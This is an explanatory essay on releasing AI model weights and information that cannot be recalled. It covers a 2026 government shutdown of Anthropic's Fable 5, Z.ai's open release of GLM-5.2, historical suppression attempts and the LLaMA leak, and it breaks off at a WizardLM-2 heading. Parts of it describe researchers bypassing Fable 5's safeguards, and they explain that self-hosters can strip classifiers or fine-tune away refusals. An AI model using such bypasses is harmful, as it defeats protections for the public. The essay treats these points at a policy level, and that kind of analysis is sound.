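# Irreversible release: model weights and dangerous knowledge that cannot be recalled

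## What it means that a release cannot be taken back

An irreversible release is the publication, leak or theft of something that its source can no longer withdraw, correct or monitor because other people have copies. In artificial intelligence this is usually a trained model, but a research method or the genetic sequence of a virus can raise the same problem. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how much irreversibility should count in deciding whether to publish. Two events four days apart in June 2026 made this disagreement concrete, when a government order made one powerful model unavailable and another was released in a form that no such order could undo.

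On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government putting export controls on its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The two models are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either one, in the United States or abroad, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the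 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a narrow flaw. This was a recall because it ended other people's ability to use something already released.

Access came back in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, it lifted all the controls, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

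The other model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Some sources date its release to 13 June and others to 16 June. On 13 June, Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding plan access to the model on the company's own servers. On 16 June, it made the model available to download under a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell it. Z.ai could still have withdrawn the model during the three days between. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, records both steps, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), also gives 16 June for the open release. By 17 June, nine providers were offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and anyone with enough disk space could keep a copy. CAISI judged it probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, though some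 months behind the best closed ones.

Z.ai made this a selling point. In a statement of 13 June, its founder, Jie Tang, regretted the "sudden restriction" of certain frontier models and argued that access to advanced AI should not be "subject to revocation at any moment". The forum thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, started by aloknnikhil, preserves the text. Tang set the subscriber launch for 5:21, the time of the letter to Anthropic. The motive was at least partly commercial; Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thought a Saturday launch so unusual that Z.ai was probably seizing a marketing opportunity. But the customer worry that Z.ai exploited was real. Shen noted in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026) that the shutdown raised concerns about the reliability of American AI infrastructure. The Chinese business outlet Huxiu, in *智谱发布GLM-5.2全量开源，借竞品停服窗口期对冲IPO不确定性*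 (2026), described the open licence as insurance for companies that cannot tolerate an interruption. Such companies want a downloadable model because nobody can take it back, which is also why it alarms security officials.

### Hosted models and open weights

A trained language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training to improve the model's outputs. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a 1.51-terabyte file that fits on one ordinary hard disk, although running the model takes far more expensive equipment.

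With a hosted model, only the provider needs to hold that file. Users send text to the provider's servers and get text back. A model has open weights when the developer publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

The June episode showed most of what a host can do. Anthropic kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. It ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. It could also fix faults centrally. The government had acted on a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless programming work. Every user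 who returned on 1 July got the repaired version. A host can also close a single customer's account or shut off access for everyone, as happened on 12 June.

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot rescind access, cannot moderate use and mostly cannot see it, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in a 2024 report on open weights. The developer can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. Users can also remove the safeguards. A classifier is a separate program, so someone running the model on their own machines can leave it out. A habit of refusing is trained into the weights, and further training on a modest set of new examples (fine-tuning) can change it. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resists manipulative prompts and found it potentially more resistant than other Chinese open models, but added that people who host a model themselves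 can circumvent its safeguards however well it does on such tests.

The difference between hosted and open models is less sharp than this suggests. Hosted safeguards fail too. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, and expects that someone will eventually find a universal one. Governments can also still restrict some uses of open weights. NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal pressure more effective. Few people own the hardware for a 1.5-terabyte model, so most will rent it from a company that can keep logs, refuse requests and obey a court. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. An order against the American companies serving GLM-5.2 would probably have cut its use in the United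 States considerably. But it would not have removed any existing copies, and the people most determined to misuse the model are presumably the ones who would take the trouble to run it privately.

A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending its records to anyone, which NTIA counted among the benefits. The same privacy prevents the developer from seeing when someone misuses the model.

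### The one-way door

A choice that cannot be undone is usually called a one-way door, a term from business. In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, its founder Jeff Bezos divided decisions into one-way and two-way doors. He wrote that one-way decisions should be made slowly and with wide consultation, because they cannot be reversed if the result is bad. Most decisions can be reversed, and he thought a capable person or small group should make those quickly.

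Bezos was mainly complaining about excessive caution. He thought large companies apply the heavy process to everything and stop inventing. Amazon's letter for 2016 adds that most decisions can be made with about 70% of the information one would like, as long as one is good at noticing and correcting mistakes. This is sensible advice for a hosted model, but it depends on being able to correct mistakes, and a developer who has published a model's weights may notice a mistake and be unable to correct it.

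The government could reverse the shutdown of Fable 5, which mattered because the order may well have been a mistake. When Anthropic tested other models on the Amazon findings, all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic was hardly a neutral party, but if it was right, the result of the government's error was that customers lost less than three weeks of access and American providers lost some trust. If the report had revealed something truly dangerous, and Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same letter from the government would have had very little effect.

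The image of a one-way door fits the publication of weights imperfectly. In a footnote, Bezos remarks that companies which habitually rush through one-way doors "go extinct before they get large". That deters a company only if it suffers for its own mistakes, and a developer who publishes a dangerous model may benefit greatly while others bear the harm. Bezos also reserved the term for decisions that are consequential as well as irreversible, and people tend to forget the first condition. A model that writes mediocre verse is as impossible to recall as one that writes working exploits, because irreversibility makes a bad outcome last but has no bearing on whether the outcome is bad.

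Some people expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever any single developer does, and so propose a resilience strategy. This relies on society to prevent, absorb and repair the harm, for example with faster software repairs, better disease surveillance or stocks of vaccine. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, list societal preparedness alongside technical safeguards and new standards as ways to make open models safer. The strategy is attractive mainly because it does not depend on recalling anything, but the defences must be ready in time and good enough, because the model cannot be withdrawn if they fail.

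### Four kinds of irreversibility

People who call a release irreversible may mean any of four things, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude another.

People who say a release cannot be taken back may mean that nobody can delete the copies. This is the plainest sense, and it applies only once somebody else has the file. GitHub, the software-sharing company, told NTIA that even material posted publicly is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when platforms and communities pick it up. An unnoticed upload might still be recoverable after an hour, but GLM-5.2 was not recoverable by its second day, when it had nine providers.

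People who say a release cannot be taken back may mean that the developer cannot update the safeguards in copies people already have. Z.ai can publish a more careful version of GLM-5.2, but it cannot make anyone install it, and those who want the version with weaker safeguards will keep it. This problem is separate from being unable to delete the copies. If everyone had a copy of a file that needed new permission from the developer every day, the developer could still change the safeguards even though it could not delete the copies. Ordinary model weights have no such mechanism.

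A third possibility is that a release shows people something can be done, which they cannot unlearn. A research group that knows a result is attainable no longer has to wonder whether to try, and can spend its money on working out how. People can learn this from hosted models as easily as from open ones. Anthropic has announced that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Competitors still knew this after the model was turned off on 12 June. Such knowledge should help rivals most where they doubted the result was possible, and very little where they were already halfway to achieving it.

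Finally, some harms are permanent. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again or bring back the dead. This kind of permanence doesn't depend on copies either. One conversation with a hosted model could in principle lead to a death, and shutting the model down afterward would not reverse it.

Whether permanent harm should block a release in advance depends partly on whether small disasters come before large ones. Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that societies much prefer reacting to threats to preparing for them. He expects criminals to use open models for hacking and do billions of dollars in damage, and governments to clamp down long before anything collapses. Even in biology, he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as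 effective, so a small attack should serve as a warning. The best counterargument, which he raises himself, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack in between. A ban after the first disaster would also stop only new releases and commercial hosting, because models already downloaded can't be recalled. The argument therefore works only if those models can't do anything much worse than the disaster that prompted the ban.

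### A password, a software flaw, a genome and a model

The four senses come apart when one tries them on different kinds of leaked information.

When a password leaks, nobody can delete the copies, but this hardly matters because the owner can change the password and make every copy worthless. The leak also doesn't show that anything new is possible. Only the harm may be permanent, because changing the password doesn't undo whatever the thief read before then.

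A software flaw with a patch is a good deal worse than a single compromised lock, because the vendor writes the patch once but millions of owners must each install it. Some install it that night and others never do. Until they do, attackers can use the published description of the flaw against them. The patch itself can also help attackers, who compare the old program with the new one to see what changed. Knowing that a flaw is possible also matters more with software, because people who learn of a new type of flaw in one program look for it in others.

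A pathogen's genome, if it works at all as a weapon, may stay useful for decades after its release, because people cannot change their bodies the way they can change a lock. Vaccines and treatments are the closest thing to a patch, but they take months or years to develop, protect only the people who receive them, and do not exist for some diseases. If a laboratory has made a virus more transmissible, releasing its genome also reveals that this can be done, whereas the genome of a virus already circulating in nature reveals nothing new about what is possible. Getting from a sequence to a pathogen still takes a lot of work, and how much skill it requires is a large, separate question.

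A model file resembles the genome in that the developer can't change anything after release to make the copies useless. It differs from the other three cases because it is general. A password opens one account and a flaw affects one program, but a capable model can be used to look for new flaws after the owners have repaired the old ones. Its holder can also alter it. It is easier to contain in only one respect, which is that, unlike a password, it takes substantial hardware to use.

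The harmless leak seems to differ from the grave one in whether anyone can change the thing the information works on, how fast they can do it, and how many people have to act. Permanence cannot explain the difference, because the copies are permanent in all four cases. Asking about these factors is also more useful for a model than asking whether its release is reversible, since the answer to that is nearly always no. The answers can vary between uses of the same model. If it is used to attack one company's servers, a few engineers can change the target within a day, but they cannot do that if it is used to attack human biology.

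### Whether old weights become safe

One hopeful reply is that models become obsolete. Nobody can recall GLM-5.2, but in a few years defenders will have far better models than the people still using it.

For some harms, an attacker has to be ahead of the defenders. The danger from a fixed set of weights then depends roughly on the gap between their capability and the strength of the relevant defences. That gap shrinks as the defences improve, so the hopeful reply is correct in these cases. Other harms require only a certain level of capability. The danger then depends on whether the weights meet that level, which doesn't change over time.

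Finding software vulnerabilities is mostly of the former kind. If defenders run a newer model over their code first, the older one has less left to find. The capability in the Amazon findings may have aged this way, since by June 2026 even small models could reproduce the exploit, and Anthropic says defenders use abilities of that level every day. But *d(t)* rises only when owners repair the flaws, and their record is not encouraging. In August 2026 Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, which had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects in work with Chinese security teams. SemiAnalysis reports that the flaws had been there for 26.6 years on average, and the oldest dated from 1981. AI may now be clearing such backlogs quickly, but equipment that nobody updates will stay vulnerable to old models.

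Other harms require only a fixed level of capability. Alexander's list of what criminals might do with open models includes harassment and child sexual abuse material, and a model that can produce these today will still be able to in ten years. The same is true of a model that could talk a novice through making a known biological agent, if such a model exists. People will be no less vulnerable to anthrax in 2036 unless they are vaccinated. Governments can try to raise *T* by controlling materials or screening orders for synthetic DNA, and much of any resilience strategy consists of such measures. But these policies make the old weights safer only while they are in force, so they have to last as long as the copies do.

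*c* does not stay fixed either. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a finished base model to do particular work. In about two months, the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning real vulnerabilities into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and the number of tasks completed in two hours on ExploitGym, a similar test, rose from 29 to 105. Alexander thinks that outsiders can use an open model but not really improve on it, and most of them do lack Z.ai's data and computing power. But Z.ai has published the software it uses for this kind of training, and a well-funded group or a government could attempt something similar with the weights it already has. More people will also be able to run the original weights as chips get cheaper. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July, is therefore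 best read as a lower bound, because it measured what those weights could do with the methods available that summer.

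## Attempts to suppress information after publication

Governments and companies often try to suppress information that has already got out, even though nobody can find and delete every copy. Well-known attempts to suppress an article about the hydrogen bomb, a program for copying DVDs, a number that unlocks high-definition discs and the plans for a plastic gun all failed. But studies of website blocking in Britain and China suggest that suppression can work, at least on people who don't want the information very much.

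### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing American magazine, was preparing to print an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance. He had spent two years reading public sources and talking to physicists and former laboratory staff, as the historian Wellerstein recounts in *From classified to commonplace*. Two of his sources were encyclopedia articles by Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the original design. Morland (1999) writes in *The Holocaust Bomb* that their drawings gave away part of the design. He thought secrecy kept ordinary people out of the debate about nuclear weapons, and he wanted to show that there was little secret to keep.

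The US government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. Under the act's "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from library books, until the government declassifies it. The article had not yet appeared, so the government was trying to prevent its publication. But much of its content was already public, and the court had to decide whether suppressing the article could still achieve anything.

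In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He based his decision on a "disparity of risk", since a mistaken ban on publication could be reversed later and a nuclear war could not. The problem with this reasoning is that it favours the censor whenever the alleged disaster is large enough, and Warren never estimated how likely the disaster was.

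Meanwhile, the secret was also available elsewhere. A researcher helping the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report in the public section of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Both sides agreed that it revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Officials had declassified it by mistake, and it had been on the open shelves for at least three years, as Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, complained that June in remarks recorded by the Minnesota broadcaster MPR (1979). In its own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had stated at least one of the concepts.

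Warren still kept the injunction in place. In its June ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin held that a declassification error did not put the report in the public domain, and that the newspaper articles were guesswork. Only Morland had described all three concepts accurately and in detail. This argument has merit, because a reader who finds one correct account among 25 guesses doesn't know which one to believe. But the government weakened it by going to court, which more or less publicly confirmed that Morland was right.

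Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described his own version of the design in a letter, which the government promptly classified. On 16 September the Press Connection, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the whole letter. The Justice Department gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. It also dropped its case against a student newspaper in Berkeley. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, seven newspapers printed the letter. Morland's article ran in the November issue, about six months late, and by then the case had cost the magazine $150,000. No higher court ruled on the born-secret doctrine, which is still law.

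Hydrogen bombs did not spread as feared. Wellerstein found in 2008 that no new country had developed one during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998 and North Korea claimed one in 2017, but there is little reason to think publication helped either country. Morland reports that the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had initially told him that millions would suffer, later decided that publication had probably helped by making bomb design less glamorous. The attempt at suppression failed, but this may not have mattered much, because information was not the main obstacle to building the weapon.

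### A program for copying DVDs

Film companies encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS appeared online, and anyone could use it to remove the encryption and copy a film to a computer. Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Finds Trade Secret Protection May Outweigh Free Speech Claims* identifies a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, as the reported source. Other sites soon had copies. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses CSS to manufacturers, sued people who had posted the program and others who had only linked to it.

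One of them was Andrew Bunner, a Californian programmer who, according to the law firm note *California Appellate Court Rules DeCSS Ban Unlawful*, believed that DeCSS would be useful to people running Linux, a free operating system. A judge ordered Bunner to stop publishing it in January 2000. The case then moved through the California courts for four years, mostly over whether the order violated his right to free speech. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) dissolved the order on simpler grounds. By the time the judge issued it, so many people had the program that CSS was probably no longer a secret the court could protect. The court added that a secret may survive if a posting is obscure or brief enough that the people who would care about it never see it.

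California's supreme court ruled that the association could not use California courts to sue a Texas man who had posted DeCSS, as CDRinfo reported in *Justices decree DVD show must go on*. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

The film studios did better in New York, where they sued the hacker magazine *2600* under federal copyright law. In August 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan banned the magazine from posting DeCSS or linking to it. He admitted he was troubled by the thought that the ban came too late, since the program had already spread. But he reasoned that if wide copying excused further copying, people could defeat the law by copying faster. His point about incentives seems right, and it is probably the best reason for enforcing a rule against information that has already spread. The ban had no visible effect on the availability of DeCSS. Programmers printed the code on T-shirts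 and rewrote it as a long poem in haiku.

Legal action was more effective against companies that sold DVD-copying programs. Courts stopped two American companies from selling them, 321 Studios in 2004 and RealNetworks in 2009. People who wanted to copy a film then had to look for a free program, though they could still find one within minutes.

### The number that unlocked the discs

HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, the successors to the DVD, used a newer encryption system called AACS. On 11 February 2007, arnezami, a member of an internet forum, published a key that unlocked the discs then on sale. The key was a 16-byte number, short enough to write on the back of a hand.

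For two months hardly anyone outside a few specialist forums noticed the number. In April the body that licenses AACS began sending legal letters to websites that carried it. On Tuesday 1 May a letter reached Digg, a news site where users voted stories onto the front page. Digg deleted posts that contained the number and closed some of the accounts behind them. Its users responded by posting the number so many times that it took over the front page. That night the founder, Kevin Rose, announced that Digg would stop deleting it and accept the consequences. A Google search for the number found about 9,400 pages on Tuesday afternoon, nearly 300,000 the next morning and almost 700,000 by Friday. People put the number in songs and tattoos, and nobody went to court over it.

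The licensing body could also have manufacturers press new discs that needed a different key. Changing a leaked password makes the leak harmless, but the same remedy failed here because a computer playing a disc still had to hold the key in its memory, where its owner could look for it. By 17 May, a week before the new discs reached the shops, people were reporting that someone had extracted the new key from a preview copy of the *Matrix* films, and it was public by 23 May. The old key would have continued to work on the old discs in any case, since nobody was going to collect them from people's homes and replace them.

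### The plastic gun

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted the plans for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed parts. Users downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down, saying that posting them where foreigners could download them might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. Wilson complied, but other people had already put copies on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, where they stayed up.

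Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it post files while the case continued. The judges reasoned, much as Warren had in 1979, that a delay would be temporary if the group won, while files posted in the meantime would stay on foreign sites forever even if it lost. This reasoning makes sense for files that nobody has seen yet, but the Liberator files had been published three years earlier.

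In 2018 the government reversed its position and agreed to let the group publish from 1 August. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, blocked the agreement the day before it took effect. The group argued that the order was pointless because the files were already available. Lasnik did not accept that this made publication harmless, since a practised user might be able to find the files online, but an open website would offer them to everyone. Wilson responded by selling the files to individual customers. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online, and an appeals court let that rule go ahead in 2021. The Liberator plans are still easy to find, but they have become fairly unimportant because hobbyists have since designed much better guns and published those plans too.

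### Why the copies won

The most obvious reason for these failures is that copying information is far easier than suppressing it. A person can copy a file in a second, but to suppress that copy, a lawyer has to find it, identify someone responsible for it and send a letter or file a claim. While the association pursued Bunner through three courts, anyone with a modem could have made as many new copies as they liked.

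Suppression also depends on how many people hold the information and whether they will cooperate. The government could negotiate with *The Progressive*, an identifiable publisher with assets, but not with everyone who might work out the design. Hansen defeated the injunction even though he was never a party to it. The holders are also usually spread over several legal systems. For example, a California court's order had no effect on a teenager in Norway and apparently little on someone in Texas.

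Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. The technology writer Mike Masnick named this the Streisand effect in 2005. Two years earlier, the singer Barbra Streisand had sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house, one of 12,000 pictures in a survey of the California coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, twice by her own lawyers. In the following month, more than 420,000 people visited the survey's website. Psychologists explain this partly by reactance, the tendency to want something more once somebody forbids it, but publicity alone may be enough, since most people who looked at the picture had not known that it existed.

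Among the four cases, the Digg revolt is the best example of attempted suppression drawing attention to information, since the number became famous only after the legal letters went out. The effect was weaker with the Liberator, because the 100,000 downloads came before the State Department acted. The typical effect also seems to be much smaller than in the famous cases. Researchers who compared banned books in the United States with similar titles found in 2025 that a ban raised circulation by about 12% on average. That increase is modest even though book bans get a good deal of press coverage, and most legal letters to websites get none.

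### Blocking one piracy site, and blocking 53

Blocks on film piracy sites test whether suppression can work while the material remains on the internet, where people with modest technical skill can still reach it. British courts have ordered such blocks since 2011, and by April 2015 the orders covered more than 125 sites. Three rounds of blocking allow a useful comparison. In 2012, the courts told the country's six main internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay. They ordered the same providers to block 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

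*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records to study how people in Britain responded when piracy websites were blocked. Nearly everyone there faced the same blocks, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. It therefore compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. If a block changes behaviour, heavy users' behaviour should change most, starting when the block begins.

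Blocking The Pirate Bay alone achieved very little. Its users moved to other piracy sites or got round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which lets a computer appear to be in another country. They did not make a lasting switch to paying for films. After the larger blocks of 2013 and 2014, people who had used the blocked sites increased their visits to paid streaming services by about 8% and by 7% to 12% respectively. They also made fewer visits to some piracy sites that were still open.

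Danaher and colleagues think this happened because finding a replacement takes effort. Someone who loses one favourite site probably knows another, but someone who loses twenty has to search among unfamiliar sites, some of them full of malicious software, and a cheap subscription starts to look attractive. The 2013 data count against a rival explanation, that a big block makes people afraid of the law, because that fear should have reduced all kinds of piracy. Visits fell at cyberlockers, which store films for download, but not at torrent sites, which help people fetch films from each other. Several of the blocked sites listed links to cyberlockers, so losing them would have made cyberlocker films in particular harder to find. For 2013, however, this inference rests on only ten groups of users.

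The effect was also small in absolute terms. Affected users made between 0.155 and 0.253 extra visits a month to paid services, or about one extra visit every four to six months. The records cover only three months after each block, so people may have later found new sites and resumed pirating. The film industry's trade association also helps fund the research programme behind the study, though Danaher and colleagues state that it had no control over the work. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that suppression cannot work while copies exist, because some people stopped pirating films even though the blocks did not remove any from the internet.

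Shutting down a site seems to be much more effective when the site holds the copies than when it only links to them. In 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, a file-hosting site. This removed over 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material and broke links on many other sites. Two studies that Danaher and colleagues cite found that legal sales of big films then rose. When German authorities closed Kino.to, which only provided links, new linking sites replaced it and piracy did not fall overall.

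### Friction in China

China blocks many foreign websites with a system called the Great Firewall. Anyone with a VPN can get past it, but researchers' estimates of the share of Chinese internet users who do so have ranged from 3% to 15%. In the spring and summer of 2014, Hong Kong, which had no such firewall, had about 65 times as many active Twitter users per internet user as the mainland.

*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) describes three ways a government can control information. It can threaten people who read or spread the information (fear), make it slower or more troublesome to reach (friction), or bury it under other material (flooding). Weak friction can be enough, because most people are impatient and only mildly interested in any particular piece of political news. Friction works best when nobody notices it, since a reader who gets an error message may blame the connection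 and move on, while one who knows that a censor is responsible has a reason to look for a way around it.

On 29 September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. This gave Roberts and another political scientist, William Hobbs, an unusually clear test of what happens when people do notice censorship. They collected public posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China, so anyone still posting after the block had to be using a VPN. The average number of daily users in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, a large drop for a block that took a few minutes to evade. The 53% who kept posting had received more likes and comments before the block than those who stopped, so they probably had more to lose.

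When China blocked Instagram, one VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in the country to the sixth. People who had installed a VPN to look at photographs could now see everything else the firewall hid, and many did. New sign-ups to Twitter from the mainland jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block, and views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China censored rose by about 160,000. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the Streisand effect because Instagram itself lost users, while the audience grew for other material that the government had successfully kept from these people for years.

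They expect this kind of backfire when a block is sudden, what it removes is hard to replace, and evading it carries little risk of punishment. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2020) found that the pandemic also led more people to bypass the firewall, even without a new block. So friction is weakest when people most want the information, which is often when a government most wants to keep it from them. But in the months after the 2014 block, the Chinese government made VPNs harder to use, and some of the new Twitter users presumably drifted away.

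### The suppressions that nobody hears about

The four famous cases are a biased sample because successful suppression tends to go unreported, and lawsuits happen only when someone refuses to comply. When a website deletes a page after receiving a letter, there is no trial or revolt, and usually no news story. In May 2007 the AACS licensing body said that numerous websites had cooperated with its takedown requests. The claim served its interests but was probably true, and those websites do not appear in lists of failed takedowns.

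In an older and quieter case, from March 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission objected to several statements in an article about the hydrogen bomb after *Scientific American* had printed the issue. *Born secret* (2021), a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, recounts that an official watched thousands of copies burn, although all the statements had already appeared in public. Today in Civil Liberties History's *H-Bomb “Secret” Explodes* gives the number as 3,000. The magazine complied, and no rival paper rushed to print the deleted statements. The incident is known partly because the publisher complained afterwards, and historians cannot count successful suppressions that were never made public.

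Censors sometimes cannot tell whether they have succeeded, because they cannot count copies they never knew about. After officials took the Los Alamos report off the open shelves, Warren read the evidence about who had used the library and could not tell whether foreign agents had seen the report. If the civil liberties researcher had never come across it, officials might have removed it without anyone noticing, but they still would have had no way to learn whether they had acted in time.

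This bias makes it difficult to say how often suppression works. The studies of Britain and China are more informative than the famous stories because they followed ordinary users whether or not a block succeeded. But they only looked at blocks imposed by courts and a powerful state and enforced through every major internet provider in the country. An AI company sending a takedown letter has far less power. The studies also had to look at information that many people want casually, because otherwise there would have been too few users to study.

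### Who gives up and who does not

Takedowns can deter a fair number of casual users by making information less visible and harder to get. How much this helps depends on the harm. Piracy does damage in proportion to the number of people who do it, so a film company that stops a tenth of them prevents a tenth of the damage. Something similar may hold for home-made guns, because a person who is angry tonight may lose interest before they have found the files and printed the parts. Lasnik's point about the open website is strongest in such cases.

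A takedown that stops only casual users does less good when one success is enough to cause a disaster. If 100 people want to copy a film and a takedown stops the 90 casual ones, it prevents 90 copies. Suppose instead that the 100 people want to use published information for an attack, and that each of the 90 casual users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, while each of the 10 determined users has a 1 in 20 chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%, and stopping all the casual users lowers it only to about 40%.

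These numbers are invented, and the result assumes that the people who persist are also the more dangerous ones, which is plausible but not certain. The Instagram users who stayed were the most attached to the service, and attachment isn't the same as skill. A takedown might stop a talented but lazy person and not an incompetent fanatic, and would then do more good than the example suggests. Planning on this would be unwise, especially against an attacker such as a foreign intelligence service, which has both skill and patience. The same reasoning should apply to AI model weights that someone has already downloaded.

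A takedown can deny information to a determined person if it comes before that person has a copy and nobody else is willing to supply one. This is most likely in the first hours, when the few people with copies are friendly or easy to find. After that, a takedown can at best delay access. The injunction against *The Progressive* delayed publication by about six months, while the replacement AACS key became public before the new discs went on sale. For people relying on resilience, a delay helps only if they can finish a defence before it ends.

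## Model weights that leaked or were withdrawn

Since 2023, developers have tried several times to recall AI models that had leaked or that they regretted publishing. In the best-known cases, takedowns removed the official copy and many of the unofficial ones on large platforms, but outsiders kept circulating the model, and anyone willing to search a little could still get it.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It shared the weights only with approved applicants from universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The same day, somebody proposed adding the link to Meta's documentation. A torrent has no central server, so closing one website doesn't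 stop people from sharing the files.

Meta's restriction on access to LLaMA had lasted a week when the model leaked. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its decision to share the model with researchers. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that users soon put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove its copies, and Hugging Face did.

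Two weeks later Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Meta's agent had checked a sample of the copies that other users had made of the script and believed that most of them infringed too (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). GitHub therefore took down the original and its copies, 403 repositories (project folders) in all. It could find them because it records which repositories users have copied from which. It has no such record of files that leave the site, and the torrent stayed online. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, free software that made it practical to run the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop.

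Meta's legal position was weaker than its success with GitHub suggests. A draft reply of 31 March, posted on GitHub and apparently written by a chatbot, argued that nobody can own the copyright in weights trained on public data. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that facts, including data, are generally not protected by copyright. If a user formally disputes a notice, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court. A user who disputed Meta's notice could therefore have forced Meta either to sue over an unsettled legal question or to let the script return.

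The takedowns probably kept some casual users away, and they gave companies a reason not to build products on LLaMA. But on 18 July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. After that, few people had reason to look for the leaked model, so the takedowns were useful to Meta for a little over four months at most.

### WizardLM-2

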